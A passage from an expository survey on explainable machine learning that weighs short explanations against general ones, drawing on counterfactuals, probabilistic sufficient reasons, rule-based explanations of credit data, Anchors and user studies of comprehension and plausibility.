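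The decision has two counterfactual explanations. Getting a large deposit would reverse it, and so would getting both a home and a guarantor. {deposit} ranks higher on parsimony because it has only one literal. Comparing their generality requires counting the combinations of the six features for which each is also a counterfactual explanation.

| Counterfactual | Values an applicant must have | Combinations with these values | Already approved | Extent |
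|---|---|---|---|---|
| {deposit} | no deposit, a permanent job, no missed payments, no other debts | 4 | 1 | 3 of 64 |
| {home, guarantor} | no home, no guarantor | 16 | 1 | 15 of 64 |

The deposit helps only people who already meet the other three conditions, while a home and a guarantor together secure approval whatever the other features are. In the terms of Ignatiev and colleagues, the deposit needs a support of three features, and the other change needs none. Parsimony depends only on how many features change, not on how many have to stay as they are. Adding the size of the support to the number of changed features gives four for {deposit} and two for {home, guarantor}, so the more general change has the lower total.

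This sum is only a rough guide because it ignores the other exclusions that affected the scores of equally short counterfactuals in the congressional example.

At radius 1, the order is the same but the gap is smaller, with {deposit} holding for 3 of the 7 instances and {home, guarantor} for 4. In the whole feature space, the gap grows quickly with the number of conditions attached to the deposit. With ten conditions instead of three, {deposit} would still hold for 3 combinations, but {home, guarantor} would hold for 2,047.

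The same refusal has two sufficient reasons, {no deposit, no home} and {no deposit, no guarantor}. Each has two literals and covers 16 of the 64 combinations, so they tie on both criteria, as the derivation predicts. An experiment on sufficient reasons alone would find no conflict between the rankings in this model, even though one exists for its counterfactuals.

Both changes would work for the applicant today, but {home, guarantor} is more general, which matters if the applicant's other circumstances might change before the next application. If the applicant loses the permanent job, a deposit no longer helps, but a home and a guarantor still do.

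### Concepts in vision models

A longer explanation can be the more general one, and experiments can measure how often this happens in practice. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of explanations with their coverage for image classifiers. The explanations consist of concepts such as "taxi" or "forest" instead of pixels.

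An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and assigns a class to that list. CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, makes it possible to find the direction in the representation that corresponds to a word. A program can then erase a concept by setting its strength to zero. A set of concepts is sufficient for an image if the class stays the same after the program erases every other concept in the vocabulary. A set is a counterfactual explanation if erasing it changes the class. In both cases, no smaller part of the set may have the same effect.

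The experiments used CLIP, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19. The images came from RIVAL10, which contains animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which contains satellite pictures. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues grouped images by how the model classified them, such as frogs it classified correctly or lakes it mistook for pasture. They used up to 700 images per group, although groups of errors usually had fewer than 100. An explanation's coverage is the share of images in the group that it explains, with each concept pointing in the same direction, present or absent.

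The experiments combined three ways of erasing concepts with three search programs. For one group, a search found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image. In most groups, however, ten or fewer explanations together covered every image.

Explanations with one or two concepts generally had higher coverage than those with three or more. Canizales and colleagues conclude that looking for long explanations is unnecessary. They plot the distributions and call the correlation between length and coverage negative, but do not give a coefficient.

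This is evidence that the two criteria often agree on real images, where agreement isn't guaranteed. Two features of the design probably make the pattern look stronger than it is. One search program tests every set of up to two concepts on every image and never tests longer ones. The other two can find longer sets, but one of them stops after 250 rounds per image, so it can miss many of the images to which a long explanation applies. The third program partly corrects for this by taking the sets found for some images and testing them on the rest of the group.

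The definition also limits how many images a longer explanation can cover. "Reptile" alone is sufficient for 94% of the frog images that CLIP classifies correctly. The pair "reptile" and "marsh" can therefore be an explanation for at most the other 6%, because "marsh" is superfluous for the rest. A set of concepts can thus be minimal for one image and not for another, unlike the sufficient reasons in the derivation, where a set is either minimal or not for the model as a whole.

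The study lists the explanations with the highest coverage for each group, and some of the longer ones beat shorter ones.

| Model and images | Type | Shorter explanation | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frogs | sufficient | reptile: 94% | snail, no wheat: 57% |
| ResNet18, cars | sufficient | taxi: 86% | drive, no pet: 85% |
| CLIP, frogs | counterfactual | reptile: 63% | insect, no monarch: 78% |
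| CLIP, crops mistaken for a highway | counterfactual | solar: 51% | solar, court: 92% |
| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | sufficient | fog, smoke: 56% | fog, smoke, comet, duck: 96% |

The figures in the last two rows, which look like the largest exceptions, are inconsistent with the study's definition. An image cannot have both a set and part of that set as minimal explanations, so the two shares in each row should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 143% and 152%.

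One possible cause is the step that shortens explanations by removing one concept at a time. It guarantees a minimal result only if restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. When Canizales and colleagues tested this condition by adding random concepts to sufficient sets, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the group. The figure for the lakes was 99%, so this step may not be the cause there.

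The counterfactuals for frogs do not have this problem, because neither set contains the other. Erasing both "insect" and the absence of "monarch" changes the class of 78% of the frogs, while erasing "reptile" changes it for 63%. Someone who considered only single concepts would miss an explanation that applies to more of the frog images.

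## How much coverage a few exceptions buy

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, so a single counterexample among billions requires another literal, which makes the explanation longer and narrows its coverage. Allowing some exceptions can therefore improve both parsimony and generality, but it lowers precision, the share of covered instances that get the same prediction as the explained one.

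A majority vote over five yes/no features illustrates the trade-off between coverage and exceptions. The model outputs 1 if at least three features equal 1, and in the instance being explained, all five do. Fixing any three features at 1 guarantees the output. Fixing only two leaves one exception, in which the other three features all equal 0.

| Features fixed | Precision | Coverage | Instances covered | Covered instances with output 1 |
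|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1/4 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.6875 | 1/2 | 16 | 11 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 32 | 16 |

Each dropped literal doubles coverage, but exceptions make up a growing share of the added instances. Going from three literals to two adds four instances, one of which is an exception. Going from two to one adds eight, half of them exceptions, and dropping the last literal adds 16, of which 11 are exceptions.

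With more features, the same tolerance increases coverage more. In the majority vote over 15 features, an exact explanation needs eight literals and covers 1/256 of all inputs. If the required precision is 85%, four literals are enough. They have a precision of 0.887 and cover 1/16 of the inputs, 16 times as many. There are 1,365 such sets of four, compared with 6,435 exact explanations, so there are still many equally good explanations to choose from.

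For some models, allowing a few exceptions does not make a shorter explanation possible. One example is a model that outputs 1 whenever an odd number of its features equal 1. Leaving a single feature out of the explanation lowers its precision from 1 to 0.5, because the missing feature always determines the output. No explanation that omits a feature can therefore meet a precision threshold above 0.5.

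### Exact rules in credit records

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, with 23 features each, and challenged researchers to build an explainable model of default risk. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents a model built for this challenge and a type of explanation called a *summary-explanation*. This is a rule that the applicant satisfies and that has no exceptions among the recorded applicants. For one applicant, the rule was an external risk score of at most 63 and a revolving balance of at least 73% of the credit limit. The model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the dataset who met both conditions.

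They find such rules by solving two optimisation problems. The *minimum-length* problem is to find the fewest literals that exclude every record with the opposite prediction. Each literal that is true of the applicant excludes the records in which it is false, so this is a set cover problem. It ignores support, so the shortest rule may fit hardly anyone else. The *maximum-support* problem is to find the exact rule that covers the most records without exceeding a set number of literals.

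Chen and colleagues solved both problems for every applicant in the dataset.

| Rule | Average number of literals | Rules with support under 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Most support at the shortest length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Most support with one more literal allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Most support with two more literals allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Using support to choose among equally short rules halved the share of rules that fit almost nobody, without making the rules longer. The remaining improvement came from longer rules, which can cover more records than shorter ones even when neither has exceptions. A later version of the work, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), raises the length limit one literal at a time and returns the shortest rule whose support exceeds a threshold set by the user.

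### Allowing 15% exceptions

On large datasets, exact rules often need many literals or have little support. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes the maximum-support problem to require only 85% precision, with at most four literals per rule. This problem is much harder because solving it involves choosing which records with the opposite outcome the rule should cover, whereas an exact rule must exclude them all.

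They tested the methods on random samples of the FICO data. The table gives averages over 40 runs with 1,000 records each. For the last two columns, they applied the rules found in each sample to the full dataset of about 10,000 records.

| Rule | Support in the sample | Precision in the sample | Solving time | Support in the full data | Precision in the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest exact rule | 3.49 | 1 | 0.06 seconds | 46 | 0.75 |
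| Exact rule with most support | 30.07 | 1 | 101 seconds | 322 | 0.79 |
| Most support with 15% exceptions | 155.97 | 0.85 | 2,375 seconds | 1,543 | 0.78 |
| Fast method with 15% exceptions | 127.67 | 0.84 | 3.8 seconds | 1,266 | 0.79 |

Allowing exceptions multiplied the support by five, but switching from the shortest exact rule to the exact rule with the most support had already multiplied it by almost nine. Someone who compared the shortest exact rules directly with the relaxed ones would see a 45-fold gain and might credit all of it to the exceptions.

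The relaxed problem took almost 40 minutes per explanation, so Peng and colleagues also developed a faster method. It creates 40 small problems, each with 100 records and a quarter of the available literals, favouring those that are common among records with the applicant's outcome and rare among the others. It then solves these problems and chooses among their solutions.

With 10,000 records, the exact maximum-support problem took about 31 minutes to solve, and the relaxed one did not finish within two hours. The fast method still took less than four seconds and found rules with an average support of 962, but their average precision was only 0.77. The target was 0.85, so the support of 962 came with 23% exceptions instead of 15%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to the fixed size of the small problems, since a rule without exceptions among 100 records can have many among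 10,000.

Exact rules also became narrower as the data grew. With 1,000 records, the exact rule with the most support covered 30 records on average. With 10,000, it covered only 22. Each additional record is a potential counterexample, so a rule that allows no exceptions ends up covering a very small group.

These figures may overstate how much exceptions help when the task is to explain a model. Peng and colleagues describe the dataset as the output of a FICO model, but Chen and colleagues explain that its labels record whether borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on their payments. A simple model would usually treat two borrowers with almost identical records alike, even if only one of them repays, so exact rules are probably easier to find for a model's predictions than for whether borrowers repay.

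### Anchors

Summary-explanations require a set of records, whereas the sampling method Anchors sends altered copies of the explained instance to the model. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that is true of the instance and has a precision above a chosen threshold, which the paper sets at 95%. In one example, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is the words "not" and "bad", because the rating almost always stays positive when the program replaces the other words with similar ones. In another example, a credit score of at most 649 was enough for a model to predict a bad loan.

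If several anchors exist, the one with the highest coverage is preferable. Since the program can only estimate precision from samples, the formal goal includes a margin for bad luck:

maximise coverage(A) subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here A is the rule, τ is the precision threshold, and α is the accepted risk that the true precision is below τ. Coverage is the probability that a random altered copy satisfies the rule.

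The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of literals, so an exact search is impractical. The basic procedure starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the literal that gives the highest estimated precision, until the rule meets the threshold. To save queries, it concentrates its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

This procedure looks for a short rule and never calculates coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that short anchors probably have higher coverage and take less effort to understand. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presents an earlier version of the idea, explicitly defines the goal as finding the shortest rule with enough precision, using length as a stand-in for effort. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation for text still minimises length, because coverage can take a lot of computation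 and requires a collection of texts.

Anchors therefore defines the best explanation by generality but often searches for it by parsimony. This works only when the most parsimonious rule is also the most general. In the parcel example, the basic procedure would add {red} first, find that its precision is 1, and stop, although {heavy, fragile, uninsured} covers more parcels. Newer work mostly makes the search faster. *MAnchors* (2025), for instance, still aims for maximum coverage but speeds up the computation by storing and reusing rules.

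### Probabilistic sufficient reasons

The procedure for finding anchors is not guaranteed to find the shortest one. Researchers who want that guarantee study *probabilistic sufficient reasons*, which Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) define for yes/no features in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. A set of literals true of an instance is a δ-sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when all other features take random values. With δ = 1, no exceptions are allowed, and the guarantee is the same as for an ordinary sufficient reason.

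They use a linear model of 1,000 features to show how large the savings can be. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model outputs 1 if the total reaches 1,250. If every feature equals 1, an exact explanation needs 251 literals, one for the first feature and 250 for the others. An explanation with only the first feature has a precision above 0.999999, or less than one exception in a million, because about half of the other 999 features will equal 1 by chance and only 250 have to.

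*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) measures the reduction in explanation length for trained models. The table gives the average number of literals for six of the paper's datasets.

| Model and dataset | Required precision | Exact explanation | With exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ionosphere (radar signals) | 95% | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| Random forest, german (credit) | 95% | 12.3 | 3.2 |
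| Random forest, recidivism | 95% | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Random forest, adult (income) | 95% | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Random forest, parity5+5 (odd or even counts) | 95% | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Neural network, handwritten 0s and 8s | 99% | 28.8 | 10.1 |

As expected, the parity data gained almost nothing. For the forests, actual precision averaged between 96% and 99%, and an explanation took less than seven seconds on average. Explanations for the digits took almost six minutes, and 11 of the 100 tests ran out of time.

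An explanation that fixes 19 fewer black-or-white pixels covers about 500,000 times as many possible images. But in nearly all of them, the remaining pixels look like random noise. A precision of 99% over these images is therefore weak evidence of how often the explanation would hold for handwritten digits.

Unlike an exact guarantee, which holds in any population, a precision below 1 depends on the population. In the majority vote over five features, fixing two features at 1 gives a precision of 87.5% if each of the others is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The precision rises to 99.2% if each of them has an 80% chance of being 1, and falls to 65.7% if that chance is 30%. *ReasonX* (2026) uses uniform samples to estimate how often its contrastive rules hold, and warns that the estimates may differ from the true rate in real data because uniform sampling ignores the links between features. Using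 real records can also fail if too few of them satisfy the rule.

### Why exceptions make the search harder

A program can reject an exact explanation after finding one counterexample, but it must count the exceptions to reject an explanation that allows some. For neural networks, finding a minimum-size δ-sufficient reason is NP^PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that combines a search among candidates with a counting problem for each one. NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, so the problem is at least as hard as finding the shortest exact explanation.

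Exceptions also break the procedure that deletes literals one at a time. Suppose a bank's model blocks a payment if exactly one of the two parties is in country A. Each party is equally likely to be in any of ten countries. In the payment being explained, both parties are in country A, so the model allows it.

| Literals kept | Share of payments allowed |
|---|---|
| Sender in A, recipient in A | 100% |
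| Sender in A | 10% |
| Recipient in A | 10% |
| None | 82% |

If the required precision is 80%, the procedure cannot delete either literal, because precision would fall to 10%. It therefore returns both, although the empty explanation also meets the threshold. This cannot happen with exact explanations, because if a set of literals does not guarantee the prediction, no subset of it does either. Bassan and colleagues report that this difference is why finding even a subset-minimal explanation for decision trees is NP-hard when exceptions are allowed but takes polynomial time when they are not.

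Izza and colleagues accept *locally minimal* explanations instead, from which no single literal can be removed without breaking the threshold. In earlier tests on decision trees, 99.8% of such explanations were also subset-minimal, so cases like the blocked payments seem rare in practice. The order of deletion still matters. In one of their examples, one order leads to an explanation with one literal, while another leads to one with two.

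A general guarantee on explanation length is unlikely for larger models. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2026 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find an explanation within any bounded factor of the minimum size for every neural network or tree ensemble. This holds even if precision is measured on a dataset with one record.

They also found that the difficulty largely disappears for *global* explanations, which use one set of features for the whole model and average the precision over all instances. In the payment example, the average is 70% with no features, 82% with the sender's country, and 100% with both countries. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so deleting features one at a time works again and takes polynomial time on a dataset. But the result only identifies the features the model generally relies on, not which values were enough to get a particular payment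 through.

Linear models allow efficient explanations of single decisions. Like Fernandes and Rocha's exact method, the method of Subercaseaux and colleagues adds the most helpful features first, but it stops once the estimated precision reaches the threshold. The estimate is unreliable only if the true precision lies extremely close to the threshold. They avoid this by drawing the threshold at random from a narrow band around the requested one. If the band extends ε to either side and the accepted risk of failure is γ, the running time for d features grows roughly in proportion to d/(ε²γ²).

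A user can also fix the explanation's length and ask for the fewest exceptions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, illustrate this with a loan approval whose exact explanation has six literals, including income, debt, citizenship and length of employment. With a limit of two literals, the explanation might keep only income and debt, and 2% of the applicants who match on both would be refused.

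Their own method replaces the list of literals with a weighted sum of at most k features, which has to equal the model's output for the explained instance. Other instances with the same sum should get the same prediction, and those that don't are exceptions. Minimising the exceptions is again NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so the method minimises the average error of the weighted sum instead. Multiplying that error by (1 + e^(−σ))^k gives an upper limit on the exceptions, where a larger σ gives more weight to instances close to the explained one. With four features, the factor is 16 if all instances count equally, but only about 1.2 if σ = 3. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly near the explained instance. In experiments, the method consistently had fewer exceptions than LIME. Its explanations are somewhat less simple than a rule, however, because a reader has to add up weights to know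 whether one applies.

### When the explanation misleads the person who receives it

The main objection to allowing exceptions is that the explanation may be false for the person who receives it. The prediction it gives always matches the one the person got, but it can wrongly imply that the listed conditions were enough to determine that prediction.

A lender uses the majority vote over five features to decide whether to approve applicants. One applicant has the values (1,1,1,1,1) and another has (1,1,1,0,0). The explanation {x1, x2} has a precision of 87.5% for both, because precision depends on everyone who shares the two listed values and not on the applicant's other features. The first applicant would still be approved if any one of the other three values changed. The second would be refused if x3 changed to 0, so the explanation omits a condition that was necessary for that applicant's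 approval.

Explanations with exceptions can also contradict each other, as explanations based on a sample can. In the same model, {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} explains an approval with 87.5% precision, and {x3 = 0, x4 = 0} explains a refusal with the same precision. An applicant with (1,1,0,0,1) satisfies both. Chen and colleagues worry about the effect on trust. If a lender gives "too many accounts open" as the reason for a refusal, the applicant may know someone with just as many accounts who got a loan.

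One reply is to state the precision in the explanation. "Seven out of eight possible applicants with these two features are approved" is true no matter which applicant hears it. This helps only if readers notice the figure, and the second applicant still does not learn that x3 was decisive. The lender can find that out by changing each omitted feature in turn and checking whether the decision changes. This takes three queries here, but it would miss cases in which only a combination of changes alters the decision.

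The FICO results suggest another reply: rules without exceptions in a sample often have many outside it. The exact rules that Peng and colleagues found in 1,000 records had a precision of only 75% to 79% in the full data. The rules that allowed 15% exceptions had a precision of 78%, almost the same as the exact rules with the most support, and covered nearly five times as many people. Insisting on exactness in the sample made the rules narrower without making them noticeably more reliable. This is a strong argument against exact rules derived from small samples, but it does not apply to sufficient reasons that a solver has proved for every possible input.

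Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that people care more about an explanation's length than about tiny differences in its precision. A bank customer who asked for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997%. The researchers offer this as a plausible assumption, not a finding. It supports only small deviations from the stated threshold and doesn't address whether the customer should accept exceptions for the other 5% of applicants.

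They also note that a bank that promises 95% precision and delivers less misleads the customer and could face legal problems. The bank can avoid this by setting the method's threshold slightly above the promised precision. The explanation may then need a few more literals, but it will probably still be much shorter than an exact one.

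## What people understand and what they find convincing

The claim that bank customers care more about length than about tiny differences in precision is a guess about readers, and so are many other arguments for short or general explanations. Experiments can test such guesses, but they measure three different outcomes:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to apply an explanation correctly to new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it.
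- *Plausibility* is how readily people accept an explanation. It is a matter of opinion, so researchers have to ask people for it.
- *Usefulness* is how much better people predict the model's decisions after reading the explanation.

An explanation can be easy to apply but not very useful. Of the lender's past applicants, 4% satisfied {home, guarantor} and 30% satisfied {permanent job, no missed payments, no other debts}. Suppose a loan officer correctly guesses the model's decision for 70% of applicants, whichever conditions they satisfy. Learning the shorter rule raises the officer's accuracy to 71.2%, and learning the longer one raises it to 79%. Even if the officer misjudges one in ten of the applicants the longer rule covers, accuracy is still 76%.

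A direct test of the two rankings would give one group the shortest explanation and another group the most general one, then ask both groups to predict the same new decisions. Most experiments on this subject vary only the explanation's length or ask only for opinions.

### Which of two rules seems more plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five online experiments on plausibility, with 390 participants from the United States, Britain and Canada who made 2,958 judgments. In the experiment on length, 258 people made 1,002 of those judgments.

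Participants saw pairs of rules that programs had learned from data, and said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule with similar coverage, like the one-condition and five-condition rules for poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose topics that participants would understand but could not judge reliably, so that the answers would reflect intuition. They did not tell participants how many records each rule covered.

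The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
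| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference for the other two topics. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs, but the analysis treats each of the 250 judgments as independent, so the p-value probably overstates how confident we can be that the result extends to other rules.

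Keeping coverage similar helps isolate the effect of length, but the experiment therefore cannot show how much extra coverage would justify adding another condition to a rule. Participants also judged whether a rule seemed true of the world. A sufficient reason is guaranteed to be true of the model, so someone who receives one may judge it by other standards.

All the participants were crowdworkers, and the researchers list the absence of experts as a limitation. They do cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations that showed how every attribute counted for or against a diagnosis.

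### Why extra conditions can be convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the *conjunction fallacy*. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of participants chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and the extra detail resembles the description.

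The comparison with rules is imperfect. The second answer about Linda makes two claims, so it cannot be more likely than either claim alone. A rule with an extra condition still makes one claim, but about fewer cases. Adding a condition never makes a true rule false, so people who think a longer rule is more likely to be true are not necessarily mistaken.

A second possible cause is that people misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not only people who were both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it cover more cases.

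To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with extra screening questions, in which participants had to notice that one rule could never apply because its conditions could not all be true together. Among people who passed, the correlation for cities fell from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained statistically significant.

Part of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a mistaken preference for generality. But the new questions raised the failure rate on the screening quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the people who remained may have been more careful in other ways too.

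Longer rules also have more chances to include a condition that the reader considers relevant. In another experiment, the researchers asked people to rate the relevance of individual conditions. For rules about cities, the relevance of the most relevant condition correlated with the rule's plausibility at 0.31. For rules about mushrooms, where people rated attributes such as cap shape instead, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant attribute but −0.11 for the attributes' average relevance. One convincing condition may be enough for people to accept a rule, even if the others seem irrelevant.

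In earlier work by one of the researchers, people also tended to trust rules more when the conditions belonged to the same subject. A rule that predicts a high quality of living from a city being a European capital of culture and having many book publishers is easier to accept than one that combines the capital of culture title with the number of airlines founded in the city. Neither parsimony nor generality measures how well the conditions fit together.

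### When readers see support and precision

People who value generality should prefer a rule with more support once they can see the numbers. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this on the 32 pairs of film rules. One group saw only the rules, and another also saw how many films each rule covered and how often its prediction was correct. Each group made 160 judgments.

| Correlation with plausibility | Without the numbers | With the numbers |
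|---|---|---|
| Support | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Precision | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Seeing the numbers made people favour the more precise rule but barely changed how they treated support. The researchers attribute this to *insensitivity to sample size*, the tendency to overlook how much more reliable an estimate is when it is based on more cases.

In one of their pairs, the first rule predicts that English-language films are rated bad. It covers 995 films and is right for 52% of them. The second adds the condition that the film came out in 2010, covers 55 films and is right for 53%. With only 55 films, the standard error of the second figure is almost seven percentage points, so its one-point lead is no reason to prefer it.

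This result suggests that when explanations with exceptions are ranked and the final choice is left to readers, they may give up a great deal of coverage for a tiny gain in precision. The result is less informative about sufficient reasons, which all have a precision of 1, because readers might pay more attention to coverage when precision does not differ. The experiment measured only plausibility, so coverage could still help people predict decisions even if it does not affect which rule they believe.

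### What extra length costs the reader

Studies that ask people to use a model give more support to parsimony than studies that ask people to judge one. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, measured accuracy, response time and confidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Decision tables did better than trees and rules on all three measures, so a short explanation in an awkward layout could be harder to use than a longer one in a clear layout.

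Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 98 questions about decision trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish. Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed the survey. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves (the end points where a tree gives its answer). Over 90% of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10.

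The most important factor was *question depth*, the number of levels of the tree a person must read to answer a question. When the task is to classify one animal, question depth is the length of the path, so it is a closer match to the length of an explanation than tree size is. For this task, greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. It did not affect accuracy, but respondents classified 97.6% of the animals correctly, which left little room for a difference.

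Piltaver and colleagues also found that people checked negated statements more slowly and made more errors on them. Negation had a larger effect than added depth or leaves. Counting literals misses this difference, because "no missed payments" and "permanent job" each count as one literal even though the first may take more effort to apply.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues estimated how many more seconds people needed when explanations were more complex. Participants used lists of rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line recommended a combination of 2 or 5 items.

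| Change | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concept and defining it separately | 13.0 | 7.9 |

The effects of lines and items were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, which was meals according to the paper's text but medicines according to its table. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions. Extra length might still cause more errors among ordinary loan applicants.

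These times suggest that a third literal takes a reader only a second or two longer. The added time may be even shorter, because Lage and colleagues lengthened the recommendations rather than the conditions, and participants could scan the conditions quickly.

The last row of the table surprised the researchers, who had expected named concepts to help. When the lender replaces three conditions with "prime customer", the explanation becomes shorter, but a reader who has to look up the definition may need more time than the three conditions would have taken. The participants had not seen the concepts before, so the result may not apply to a loan officer who uses the term every day.

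A 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, as described by Fürnkranz and colleagues, found partly contrary results. Students compared pairs of models and chose the more understandable one. They favoured larger models for data about labour, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps can help people who know the subject and confuse those who do not.

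Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Piltaver and colleagues chose animals as a familiar subject and their respondents still preferred the smaller tree. Allahyari and Lavesson also collected opinions rather than answers to test questions, so their result does not contradict the finding that larger models take longer to use.

These experiments show how much harder a model is for people to apply when it is longer. None of them compares two correct explanations of the same decision that differ in coverage, so they cannot show when the extra coverage is worth the added difficulty.

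### Simplicity and scope in psychology

Psychologists have studied the related question of which explanation of an event people consider most likely. They define *simplicity* by the number of causes an explanation assumes and *scope* by the number of effects it accounts for. A 2007 study by Tania Lombrozo found that people tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes, even if those causes are less probable.

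Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, varied simplicity and scope together. In their first experiment, 221 students acted as doctors and estimated the probability that a patient had an invented illness. The explanation involved one disease or two, and in one version it accounted for one symptom or two. The students also learned how common the disease was or, if there were two, how often they occurred together.

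Scope had a large effect on the estimates, but simplicity had no significant effect. This may be because the students already knew how probable the causes were. Two diseases are usually less likely than one, so people may favour simple explanations partly because they seem more probable. That would not explain why, in Lombrozo's study, the preference persisted when the simpler explanation was less probable. In a second experiment, Shimojo and colleagues taught participants about the structure of explanations. This strengthened both effects, especially that of simplicity, which suggests that people can use simplicity but do not always think of it.

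Greater scope can make an explanation less convincing. Suppose a patient has symptom A, and the doctor has no equipment to test for symptom B. Two diseases are equally common, but one causes only A and the other causes both. Since nobody knows whether B is present, the evidence favours neither disease. Yet students judged the disease that causes both symptoms to be less likely, and the effect was large. Other psychologists, including Khemlani and colleagues, had found the same bias against explanations that predict unobserved effects.

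A general explanation also makes predictions that the reader has not seen confirmed. "A home and a guarantor are enough" implies that the lender approves every other applicant who has both. Readers might distrust this for the same reason, but these experiments do not test that, because scope is a count of one patient's symptoms, while generality is a count of instances. If the bias carries over, showing readers some of the other applicants might reduce it.

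People do not always prefer the explanation with the fewest causes. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports experiments in which people preferred an explanation that combined all the factors needed for an effect over one that named only the factor that made the difference. This resembles a preference for sufficient reasons over counterfactual explanations, but it does not support adding literals to an explanation that is already sufficient.

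Length is also only one part of simplicity. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* distinguishes parsimony (the number of elements) from uniformity (the consistency of the relationships among them). Two explanations with three literals each can differ in uniformity, which counting literals would miss.

### Preferences in recent user studies

Unlike Fürnkranz and colleagues' work on rules, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) found that people favoured shorter explanations. Participants read explanations of why a program had scheduled two meetings at particular times, each citing some of the attendees' preferences. One group compared explanations citing two and three preferences, and the other compared two with four. Participants favoured the shorter explanation, and did so much more strongly when the difference in length was greater.

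A difference between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. The people reading about meetings knew the whole situation and judged how well an explanation accounted for it, while the people reading about mushrooms had to guess whether a rule was true, so extra conditions could look like extra evidence. Someone who asks why a lender refused an application is probably somewhere between these two groups.

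Canizales and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that recommends using at most 32 concepts in a concept-based explanation. In that study, the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. Like the memory limits, these figures are a reason to reject very long explanations, but not a reason to prefer two literals over three.

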